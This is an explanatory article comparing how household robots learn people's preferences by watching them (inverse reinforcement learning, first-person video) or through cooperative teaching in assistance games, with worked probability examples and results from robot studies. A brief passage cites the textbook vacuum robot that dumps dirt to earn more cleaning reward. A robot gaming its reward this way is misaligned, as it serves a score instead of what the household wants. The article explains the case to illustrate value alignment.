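# Teaching household robots: learning from instruction compared with learning by watching people

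## What it means to teach a household robot rather than let it watch

A household robot does chores in a home, such as making coffee, folding towels or tidying a living room. Its makers can train it before they sell it, but they cannot know where a given family keeps the coffee filters or whether anyone minds a noisy grinder at six in the morning. The robot has to learn these things in the home. It can watch the people there and infer from their behaviour what they want, or they can teach it by explaining, showing, answering its questions and correcting its attempts.

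The choice has recently become a practical one. CBS News reported in August 2026, in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that start-ups were beginning to test humanoid robots for home use, though experts thought wider adoption was years away. The company 1X is taking pre-orders for a home robot called NEO. It will arrive with only basic autonomy, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it on tasks it hasn't yet learned.

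### The coffee example

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that having a robot passively observe a person making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach it to get coffee. In passive observation, the robot watches people do a task but does not take part, and the people do not adapt their behavior to the robot.

The paper does not explain why, but a likely reason is that the more skilled a person is, the less the robot sees of what it will need when something is missing or goes wrong. Someone who is good at making coffee reaches for the open bag, so the robot never sees inside the cupboard where the spare one is kept. She takes the pot off the hot plate in time, so the robot doesn't learn what to do when a pot has been left there too long. If she doesn't want steam that morning, the robot doesn't see her use the steam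 button.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have the person making coffee explain the steps, show the robot where the backup supplies are, and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for and try making coffee under the person's guidance, "even if the first results are undrinkable". This slows breakfast down. In their terms, an expert demonstration means doing the task as well as possible, as if no robot were learning. An instructive demonstration is one that a person gives so that the robot learns as much as possible, even if the task is done less efficiently.

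The example is a thought experiment. The paper's own experiments used a simulated robot on a grid, and nobody brewed anything.

### Skill and objective

The robot in that kitchen learns both a skill and an objective. The skill is making coffee. The objective is what this person wants and what she would give up to get it, including whether she prefers her coffee made quickly or quietly, whether a stain on the worktop bothers her, and whether the robot may use the last of the milk when her son has not had his cereal.

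Researchers represent a skill as a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and an objective as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is for the person. The robot does not know this function at the start. Value alignment means that the robot acts for what the person wants and not for a mistaken version of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook that one of them, Stuart Russell, wrote with Peter Norvig. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over, so a robot can be good at cleaning and still have the wrong objective.

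Robots that make good coffee already exist, and they show how much a robot can do with skill alone. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence describes a robot that made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, with a success rate above 90% on each stage of the task. These are the company's own figures. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. The company first trained the model on demonstrations, then had an expert take over the controls whenever the robot made a mistake. Finally, the robot practised while a second model scored each moment by how many steps remained until the task was complete. The score measures how close the espresso is to being finished and doesn't account for whether anyone in the house wants one.

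Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot, Memo, has also made espresso in a company demonstration, but its training is closer to watching. Jacobs reports in *The age of household robots might finally be here* that the company's workers do real household chores in $400 sensor gloves, and the recordings are used to train Memo. Here too, the recordings capture grip and motion. They may well reflect some of what the workers cared about, but the workers are not the people who will live with the robot.

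A plainer sign of skill without understanding comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many groups test vision-language-action models. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the bottle was removed, the arm still went through the grasp in empty air. When the instruction was replaced with a string such as "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar test in which the instruction named a different object in the same scene. In nearly all attempts, the models still performed the original action on the original object.

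Both papers took this as evidence that the models largely ignore language. That conclusion now looks too strong. In the tests of *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), changing the instruction did change what the robot did, but the robot switched to another behaviour from training, even when that behaviour did not satisfy the request. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six models. Three repeated the scene's old task whatever the new request. The other three mostly moved to where the requested object had been during training. When the experimenters moved the object, only one of the six models reached it with any regularity, in 42 of 200 attempts. This fault doesn't show in a familiar scene, because the object is where it was during training and a robot that follows the request behaves just like one that repeats a habit. Fetching a named object is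 also much easier than knowing what a person wants.

The reverse case, in which a robot has an objective but lacks the skill, is more familiar. Figure, a robotics company, tested its robot on tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes it had never entered. The company chose the chores, so the robot did not have to guess which one people wanted done. Figure reports that the robot completed 56% of the trials, but Gulf News notes in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that the company's figures have not been independently peer reviewed.

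Many robots now divide the work between a language model that plans and a vision-language-action model that moves the arms. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning. The best language models of October 2025 scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding. These scores are dated, because language models have improved a great deal since then. The division between planning and movement also doesn't quite match the one between skill and objective, since a planner can plan skillfully for the wrong goal.

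Learning the objective is useful even when a robot can already make espresso by copying, because the reward function is usually the most compact and most transferable description of a task, as Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that has the reward function can compute a new policy when its surroundings change. If the family buys a different coffee machine, the old movements are useless, but the preference for a quiet kitchen still holds. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, standard methods can find the policy once the robot has the right reward function. For a physical robot, finding the policy is harder than this suggests, as the espresso training shows.

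### How a robot infers an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, is the usual name for inferring a reward function from behaviour that one assumes to be nearly optimal for it. The version that Ramachandran and Amir set out has two steps. The first is a guess about how people choose:

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a, R) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′, R) / T)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the person takes, and R is one candidate reward function. Q(s, a, R) is the action's value under R, meaning the total reward she can expect if she takes the action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ open to her and makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which sets how loosely her choices follow value. She almost always picks the best action when T is near zero,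 and picks more or less at random when it is very high.

The second step is Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

D is the behaviour the robot has seen. P(R) is the probability the robot assigned to a candidate reward function before watching, and P(D | R) comes from the first formula. P(D) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the ratio of two candidates' probabilities. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the method needs only this ratio.

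Suppose a kitchen has an electric grinder, fast and loud, and a hand grinder, slow and quiet. The robot considers two reward functions and gives each a probability of one half. The values are invented:

| Action | Value if speed matters most | Value if quiet matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Use the electric grinder | 3 | 1 |
| Use the hand grinder | 1 | 2 |

One morning the person grinds by hand. With the temperature at 1, the first formula gives that choice a probability of e¹ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.12, if speed matters most, and e² / (e¹ + e²), or about 0.73, if quiet does. The choice is about six times as probable if quiet matters most. The robot started out considering the two equally likely, so Bayes' rule raises its belief in "quiet" from 0.50 to 0.86. If she grinds by hand again the next day, that belief rises to 0.97.

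Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a robot is unsure which reward function is right, its best policy is the optimal one for the average of the candidates, each weighted by its probability. Before that first morning, the electric grinder had an average value of 2 and the hand grinder 1.5, so the robot would have used the electric grinder and woken the house. Afterwards the averages are about 1.3 and 1.9, so it grinds by hand.

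How much the robot learns depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the robot treats the person as so erratic that one morning of hand grinding moves its belief only to 0.54, and it keeps using the electric grinder. If the electric grinder is broken, hand grinding is the only choice under either candidate, so the robot learns nothing from watching. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

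*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this choice rule and calls it standard. But the model carries an assumption that matters for teaching. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows a fixed rule, which doesn't change with time or with what has happened before. This lets the robot multiply the evidence from one morning by the evidence from the next. A person who notices that the robot has misunderstood, and acts differently the next day because of it, breaks the assumption.

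### Whose coffee it is

A robot could get all of this right and still make a mistake. Having inferred that coffee in the morning is worth a great deal, it might adopt the reward function as its own and get coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as the first flaw in plain IRL: "we don't want the robot to want coffee!"

They think the problem is easy to fix. The designer gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and watching the person changes only the robot's estimate of what that reward is. The Future of Life Institute illustrates Russell's version of the idea with a robot that watches someone's morning routine, learns how important coffee is to her, and makes it without being asked. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell adds that the machine must pursue what people want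 while necessarily being uncertain about what that is.

The second flaw in plain IRL, as the coffee example shows, is that a person acting efficiently teaches the robot poorly. The paper considers this flaw harder to fix than the first. It proposes the assistance game, in which the person and the robot share one reward function that only the person knows.

Researchers still disagree about how a household robot should do most of its learning. Some would rely on watching, because people do chores every day whether or not a robot is there to learn from them. Others would have people teach the robot, but disagree about whether to rely mainly on deliberate demonstrations, on spoken explanations and warnings, on showing and answering questions, or on guided trial and error, in which the robot attempts the task while a person advises, scores or corrects it. They also dispute whether guided practice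 brings the robot closer to what the person wants or only makes it better at the task. Other disagreements are over whether people teach in the way the theory expects, whether a robot should assume that they do, and how much work teaching takes for the people at home, who presumably got the robot to save themselves work.

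## The case for learning by watching people

The first argument for learning by watching is that it saves the household time. Explaining to a robot how to make coffee delays the person making it, and she then has to explain the dishwasher and the laundry too. If the robot watches instead, she makes coffee as she always does. The family gives up some privacy to the camera but does no extra work.

People are also unreliable at saying what they want. A man may tell his robot that he wants the kitchen wiped down every night, but leave the crumbs himself four nights out of five. If the robot followed his instruction, it would wipe the worktops every night for someone who, judging by his actions, hardly minds crumbs. Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences", and many trust them more than survey answers.

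Scale matters most to the companies that build robots. They usually record training data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's arms remotely. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) calls this expensive and slow, whereas video of people doing everyday things is abundant. *EXE* (2026), which trains robots on such video, says teleoperation cannot reach the same scale or diversity. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn on people's heads. One person teaching a robot for eight hours every day would need about seven years to match that.

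### Working out what a person wants

In their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell ran into the main difficulty with inferring people's aims from their behaviour. A reward function of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the all-zero answer, but it only breaks ties between reward functions that fit the behaviour and adds no evidence about the person.

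Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to manage without the right answer. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

In a kitchen, the features φ might be how long the coffee takes, how much noise it makes and how much spills. The weights w are how much the woman cares about each. The robot isn't given the weights, but it can measure the features. If it matches her average time, noise and spills, its total reward equals hers whatever the weights are, because both totals multiply the same averages by the same weights. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng's program learned several styles of driving from short demonstrations, including one that consisted of hitting other cars.

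The guarantee covers only the features on the list. If the woman also cares about not startling the cat, but the list leaves that out, the robot can match all her averages and still startle it. Trying to match her averages also doesn't help much when the robot can't achieve them. A robot with a slower coffee machine has to give up either time or quiet, and it needs to know the weight she gives each to choose between them.

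Many different patterns of behaviour can also produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the pattern that assumes nothing beyond them. In their model, the probability of a whole course of action ζ rises exponentially with its reward:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ))

This is close to the choice rule from the grinder example, applied to the whole morning at once. Ziebart and colleagues tried it on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and inferred what kinds of road the drivers preferred. This was strictly passive observation, because the drivers were at work and had no reason to change their routes to help a learner.

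A robot may not even need to see the person. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that by the time a robot arrives in a room, people have usually been acting in it for a while, so the room already reflects what they took care over. The robot considers every history that could have ended with the room as it now stands, works out how probable each history would be for a person with a given reward function, and adds up the probabilities:

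P(room now | R) = Σ P(history | R)

Suppose a vase stands on the floor between the sofa and the kitchen door. To use invented numbers, an owner who doesn't care about it has a 10% chance of knocking it over on any given day, and an owner who does care has a 1% chance. The robot starts with a belief of 0.50 that the owner cares. If the owner moved in yesterday, seeing the vase intact raises that belief only to 0.52. After thirty days, the vase would have survived a careless owner with a probability of 0.04 and a careful one with a probability of 0.74, so seeing it intact raises the robot's belief to 0.95.

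Shah and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot on small grids. They told the robot only to reach a door, but it went around a vase in the direct route because it had inferred from the unbroken vase that the owner had been going around it too. The method is attractive because people rarely think to mention the things they don't want broken.

The method is demanding because the robot has to know roughly how long the person has lived there and what would have happened to the room if he hadn't cared. For example, a vase on a high shelf would probably stay intact whether or not he cared about it, so the robot can't infer from the intact vase that he did.

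Researchers have used similar clues with ordinary household objects. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) review methods for inferring who owns an object from who carries it, and for inferring how people organise their belongings from past and current arrangements. Other methods learn a household's routine by tracking where objects appear over the day.

### Learning skills from first-person video

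The work with grids and taxi records was about learning people's aims, but most of the money and effort now goes into learning their skills. Software estimates where the camera wearer's hands are in each frame of a first-person video, and a vision-language-action model learns to predict where the hands will go next. Engineers map the hand positions onto the robot's arms and grippers.

Four recent studies measured how much this helps. Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used only 14 hours, chosen to show things the robot's own recordings lacked, such as a particular kitchen. That study came from Physical Intelligence, the company behind the espresso robot. Li and colleagues used 28 hours of people cooking. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues,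 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold.

| Study | Human video | Tasks | Robot data | Result with little or no video → with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours | Four household tasks | Broad earlier training on robots, plus recordings of similar tasks | Spice rack 32% → 71%; dresser 25% → 50%; clearing a table 53% → 63%; sorting eggs 57% → 78% |
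| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 → 20,000 hours | Rolling a shirt, sorting cards, using tongs, opening bottles, using a syringe | 100 demonstrations per task, 20 for the shirt | Average completion score 0.30 → 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | None → 28 hours | Six tasks, including stacking and pouring | 150 demonstrations per task | Success 12.0% → 41.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 18 → 1,850 hours | Simulated kitchen tasks | About 350 hours, plus further training on the test tasks | Success 38.3% → 43.8% |

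The figures are not comparable across rows, since the tasks differ and Zheng and colleagues give partial credit. The best within-row comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who ran 3,480 trials on real robots. When they tried larger amounts of robot data, the cooking video raised success from 32.5% to 53.6% with 250 robot demonstrations per task, and from 53.6% to 66.1% with 500. So at 250 demonstrations, adding 28 hours of video of strangers cooking helped about as much as adding another 250 demonstrations. This substantially reduces the number of demonstrations needed, though the benefit shrinks as the robot data grows.

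Zheng and colleagues make the strongest claim for scale. They found that the model's error in predicting hand movements, L, fell steadily with the amount of video, D:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours, but that would make the error negative well before 20,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours of video to about 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling. Lower error went with better performance on the real robot, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest amount of video tested.

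Yuan and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. Over 240 simulated trials per model, the rise from 38.3% to 43.8% is 13 more successes, which could be chance. A different type of model, which also predicts what the camera will see next, improved by about the same amount, from 39.6% to 45.4%, so the small effect is probably real. However, it took a hundred times as much video.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues' largest collection of human video is near the bottom of the range that Zheng and colleagues tested. Yuan and colleagues' models also had hundreds of hours of robot recordings to learn from in every condition, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that human video adds less when a model has that much robot data.

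Yuan and colleagues found that more human video made the models better at predicting where the wrist should go, but didn't consistently improve predictions for the fingers. They suspect that software reads small finger movements from video too inaccurately. Kareer and colleagues didn't try to estimate how far a hand was open, and let the robot learn its grip from robot data alone. But when Zheng and colleagues removed the finger data from their training, the robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon.

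All four studies still needed robot data. Kareer and colleagues found that human video brought no benefit when the model had little or no earlier training on robots, but large gains when that training had covered many scenes and tasks. The model in *EgoVLA* (2025) learned from human video but could not operate a robot without further training on a moderate amount of robot data. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, predicts that robot data will become a "thin alignment layer" on top of human video. For now, the amount of robot data used varies widely. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) combines 1,480 hours of human video with 4,530 hours of robot and simulation data. Zheng and colleagues got good results by adding only 4 hours of robot recordings and 50 hours of matching human recordings before the final training on each task. The model then reached an 88% success rate at folding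 a shirt with one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of the task.

In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced that its robots could navigate cluttered spaces after training only on first-person human video, with no robot data. This is the company's own claim, and it concerns walking through a room, which doesn't require precise finger movements.

### Were the people going about their day?

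Most of the people in the videos were not doing what they would have done anyway, so the argument that watching requires no effort from anyone does not hold for them.

Kareer and colleagues told the people they filmed to repeat each task many times and keep their hands in view of the camera, so that the recordings would resemble the ones they make with robots. They describe passive recordings of everyday life as a future step. Zheng and colleagues also recorded their 100 human demonstrations of shirt folding for the robot's benefit, with a camera set-up that matched the robot's. The people in both studies were closer to teachers than to the woman making her breakfast in the coffee example.

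The egg-sorting task shows why this matters for a robot's aims as well as its skills. The robot's own recordings showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, and only the human video showed people sorting them by colour. It is impressive that the robot picked up the rule, but the people sorted by colour because the researchers had asked them to. The robot therefore learned what the researchers wanted, and a family might sort its eggs by some other rule or not at all.

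"Passive" can be a misleading word for first-person video, which *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls "a passively scalable data source". *EgoDex*'s own dataset, collected at Apple, contains 829 hours of people in headsets performing 194 tabletop tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry. Li and colleagues class it as laboratory data. When they trained on 145 hours of it for comparison, the robot succeeded in 19.4% of trials, less than half the rate it reached with 28 hours of cooking in varied kitchens.

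That result favours natural behaviour, but it relied on extra cameras. Four or five cameras around the room filmed the people cooking, in addition to the one on their heads, and Li and colleagues used all the views to work out where the hands were. When they used software that needs only the head camera, which is all that most home recordings would offer, average success fell from about 42% to 25%, still above the 12% of a robot trained without human video. Natural movement was also harder to learn from. Two existing training methods, one of them designed for human demonstrations that resemble robot movements, reached only about 17% on the same cooking videos.

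Most of Zheng and colleagues' video is probably closer to passive observation, but it is hard to be sure because they do not explain how they recruited the wearers or what instructions the wearers had. They describe most of it as "in-the-wild", and it shows people potting plants, ironing, repairing electronics and assembling boxes. Much of it is paid work in shops and workshops. About 2,000 hours, or 9.5% of the total, were recorded in homes.

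Figure may end up with more footage of homes than anyone else. Its partner Brookfield owns over 100,000 residential units, and Figure wants to record how people move and handle objects in many kinds of household. Whether those recordings count as passive will depend on what Figure asks the people wearing the cameras to do.

So far, the good results come largely from staged video, or from natural video recorded with equipment that no home has. The technical obstacles to using ordinary recordings seem solvable with better hand-tracking. Such recordings would show families acting on their own wishes, though a robot would still have to work out what those wishes were.

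### The favourite mug

A woman who takes the same blue mug every morning may do so because it's her favourite, or just because it's nearest to the coffee machine. As long as the mug stands nearest, both explanations predict her choice equally well. As with the broken grinder, a robot that starts out giving each explanation a 50% chance will still do so after a year of watching.

Then one morning the blue mug is in the living room and a white one is next to the machine. She walks over and fetches the blue one. If it is her favourite, the probability of this is, say, 0.9. If she only ever took the nearest, it is 0.1. The robot's belief that the blue mug is her favourite becomes:

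0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second morning like it would bring the belief to nearly 0.99. The robot learns more from one unusual morning than from a year of ordinary ones, so the main reply to the complaint that many reward functions fit the same behaviour is that the robot should watch people in more varied situations. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) formalises this idea for a person who follows a choice rule much like the one in the grinder example, with a temperature that the robot knows. The robot cannot determine her reward function from her behaviour in one setting, but it can from her behaviour in two settings that differ enough, except for a constant that adds the same amount to every outcome and so never affects a choice.

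In a real kitchen, however, a robot that only watches can't arrange the variation it needs to learn from. It has to wait until someone leaves the mug in the living room. It could learn sooner by hiding the mug and seeing whether she looks for it, but then it would no longer be a passive observer, and it would be making extra work for her.

Large collections of video may help less with this than their size suggests, because the variety in them is mostly between people. Videos from a thousand other kitchens can show the robot that people often have favourite mugs, but not whether this woman has one.

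### Aims and mistakes

The calculation with the mug also assumes that the woman chooses well, apart from some random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The robot sees only the resulting policy π:

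π = p(R)

Many pairs of planner and reward function give the same policy. The woman may love the blue mug and be good at getting what she loves. Or she may have no preference, and reach for the blue mug out of a habit so strong that she walks to the living room for it. In principle she may even hate it and have a planner that always picks what she likes least, since reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged. The robot can't tell which account is true from what it saw in the living room that morning, or from watching her on any other morning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to a robot that knows what she would do in every possible situation.

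When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. The theory that she wants exactly what she does is very short, because it needs only a description of her behaviour. A true account is longer, because it has to describe her wishes as well as her habits, lapses and biases. A robot that looks for the simplest explanation is therefore likely to reject the true one.

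The woman who always picks the mug she hates is a philosopher's invention, and nobody would design a robot around her. The man who leaves crumbs on the worktop is a more serious problem for learning by watching. He may not care about a clean worktop, in which case the robot should leave it alone, or he may care a good deal but be too tired by ten at night, in which case wiping it is the help he bought the robot for. He behaves the same way in both cases. The case for watching rested on his behaviour being better evidence than his words. That conclusion was too quick, because it depended on the assumption that he chose to leave the crumbs rather than failed to clean them up.

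Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and can't get them from the behaviour itself. People can infer what others want because they already have such assumptions. When someone walks into a glass door, for example, we assume it was a mistake.

Language models may be able to supply some of this background. They have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they wanted, what they forgot and what they wish they had done. A robot could use one to set its beliefs before it starts watching. Suppose a language model gives odds of 80:20 that a person's everyday mug is her favourite. After the morning in the living room, the robot would then be 97% confident, compared with 90% if it had started from even odds. The same background knowledge would make the possibility that the woman picks what she hates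 so unlikely that the robot could ignore it.

This is a reasonable answer to the stranger possibilities that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. It is consistent with their claim that the assumptions must come from outside the behaviour, since here they come from what people have written about themselves. A robot that relies on a language model in this way is partly learning from what people say, though from people other than the ones it watches.

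A language model's general knowledge is also weakest where the household differs from the average. Hu and colleagues note that current vision-language models can recognise a cup but cannot reliably tell from its appearance whose it is or where it belongs. Similarly, a language model can supply the general fact that tired people often leave chores they would like done. But if this man would leave the crumbs on the same evenings whether he was tired or indifferent, the robot will keep the initial assumption it got from the language model until he tells it which explanation is right.

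## The case for teaching as cooperation between person and robot

If the man who leaves crumbs on the worktop would like it clean, he can show the robot by wiping it one evening while the robot watches, even though he is tired. Those two minutes of work may lead the robot to wipe it every evening for years. He has no reason to make the effort if he doesn't mind crumbs. A robot designed to assume that he reasons this way can therefore learn a good deal from one evening's wiping, whereas one designed to assume that he is ignoring it would have to attribute the wiping to his having more energy than usual.

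The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a mathematical version of this idea. It makes the robot's learning part of a task the person and the robot share, so the person has something to gain by teaching.

### The rules of the game

The definition has eight parts:

| Part | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The situations that can arise | The pot is empty, or the filters have run out |
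| Aᴴ | The actions open to the person | Fill the pot, point at the cupboard, wait |
| Aᴿ | The actions open to the robot | Fetch filters, grind beans, ask |
| T | The probability of each next situation, given the present one and what both players do | A pot left on the hot plate will probably burn |
| Θ | The possible versions of what the person wants, of which θ is the true one | Speed matters most, or quiet does |
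| R | The reward for each situation and pair of actions, given θ | A quietly made cup scores well if she wants quiet |
| P₀ | The odds of each starting situation and each θ, which both players know | Most people in flats with thin walls want quiet |
| γ | The discount that makes later rewards count less | Tomorrow's coffee counts slightly less than today's |

The game begins with a draw from P₀. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't. At every step both of them look at the situation and act, each sees what the other did, and both score the same reward. They are trying to make the expected total as large as possible:

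E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The robot's policy can depend on every situation and action so far, but not on the rewards, because seeing them would help the robot work out θ without being taught.

This total doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, but it gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach. The robot can't score well if it misunderstands what the person wants, and its later work counts towards her total too. Earlier research on teaching machines made the learner's progress the goal, whereas in an assistance game the person teaches only when doing so raises the total. If she is moving out tomorrow, she makes her own coffee instead of teaching the robot to make it. Likewise, the robot gains nothing from learning things that wouldn't change what it does, such as which of two identical spoons she prefers.

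Economists have long studied a related problem between employers and employees. Employees know things their employers don't, and they have wishes of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot's misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because if its designers could write down the right reward function, they could program it in.

### Turning two players into one planner

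A game like this looks too hard to compute. The robot needs a belief about what the person wants. To teach it well, she needs a belief about the robot's belief. The robot then needs a belief about hers. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) note in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that this series has no end. When each player in a cooperative game has private information, the running time of general methods can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

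Theorem 1 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper shows that every assistance game can be converted into a planning problem with a single decision-maker. Any pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the planning problem that earns the same total reward. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type in which the decision-maker acts without seeing the whole state of the world. It has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a situation and a version of what the person wants.

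The game can be treated as a problem for an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "slice tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich", because only she knows which she wants. θ is the only thing she knows that the robot doesn't, so it is the only uncertainty the coordinator has to track. Some best pair of policies therefore depends only on the present situation and the robot's current belief about θ, which means the robot can summarize all the breakfasts it has seen as one set of probabilities for θ.

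The theorem makes the problem much smaller, but it is still large. The coordinator has to choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations of rule and action at every step. If each player has four actions, there are 1,024 combinations with four recipes and more than four million with ten.

The coordinator is also imaginary. The best pair of policies is the best two players could do if they agreed on everything beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her half of a plan.

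### Paperclips and staples

Their argument against expert demonstrations uses an example from an office. A person needs paperclips and staples, and she goes first. She can make two items, in any mix. The robot watches her and then works alone, making either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The weight she puts on paperclips is θ, a number between 0 and 1, so p paperclips and q staples are worth

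R = θp + (1 − θ)q

The robot starts out considering every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose first that she gives an expert demonstration, making whatever is worth most to her immediately. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is equally good only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot running IRL interprets her choice using this rule. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

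Now take a person whose θ is 0.49. She likes staples very slightly better:

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

Making one of each gives her 0.02 less from her own work but 4.1 more from the robot's. An honest expert would have made two staples, and the robot would have overestimated how much she likes them.

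The same comparison shows who should do this. For someone who leans towards staples, one of each is better when

1 + 50 > 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

which means that θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, someone who leans towards paperclips should make one of each as long as θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot has no reason to change its reading once people behave like this. Those who make one of each still have an average θ of 0.5, so 50 of each is still the right response.

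This example is the proof of Theorem 3, which states that in some games of this kind, expert demonstration is not the person's best response to a robot that is running IRL. In the paper's notation, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π,

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

If a person demonstrates a task as an expert would, the robot's best response is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But once the robot uses IRL, the person does better by no longer behaving like an expert, which breaks the assumption IRL depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect experienced users to do this.

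The theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit, which is tiny in this example. Only about 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the range where one of each is better. Averaged over all possible values, an expert's total is 69, and teaching adds about 0.27, or 0.4%. The robot can already infer most of what it needs from two staples. Teaching should matter more where efficient behaviour doesn't reveal something important, as when the person making coffee never has to open the cupboard with the spare bag.

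### Demonstrations that are meant to teach

For anything larger than two paperclips, a person (or a program standing in for one) needs a quicker way to find a good demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with θ now as the list of weights. They choose the demonstration τ by this rule:

τ = argmax [ φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ]

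φ(τ) is the total of each feature over the demonstration, so φ(τ) · θ is the reward from the demonstration itself. φ_θ is the average feature totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ who chooses a little erratically. The squared distance between φ_θ and φ(τ) measures how misleading the demonstration is, and η sets how much that counts. When η is zero, the rule produces an expert demonstration. The ideal measure would be how much reward the robot later loses because of its misunderstanding, but that takes too long to compute.

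Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman values a cup of coffee at 1 and a cup of tea at 0.8, and has time to make two cups. An expert makes two coffees, worth 2. A robot that assumes a temperature of 1 predicts that someone with her tastes will make 1.1 coffees and 0.9 teas on average, so if she makes two coffees, it will infer that she values tea much less than she does. One of each is worth only 1.8 but almost matches the robot's prediction. The squared distance from that prediction is 1.62 for two coffees and 0.02 for one of each, so she should make one of each if η, the weight on this distance, is above 0.125.

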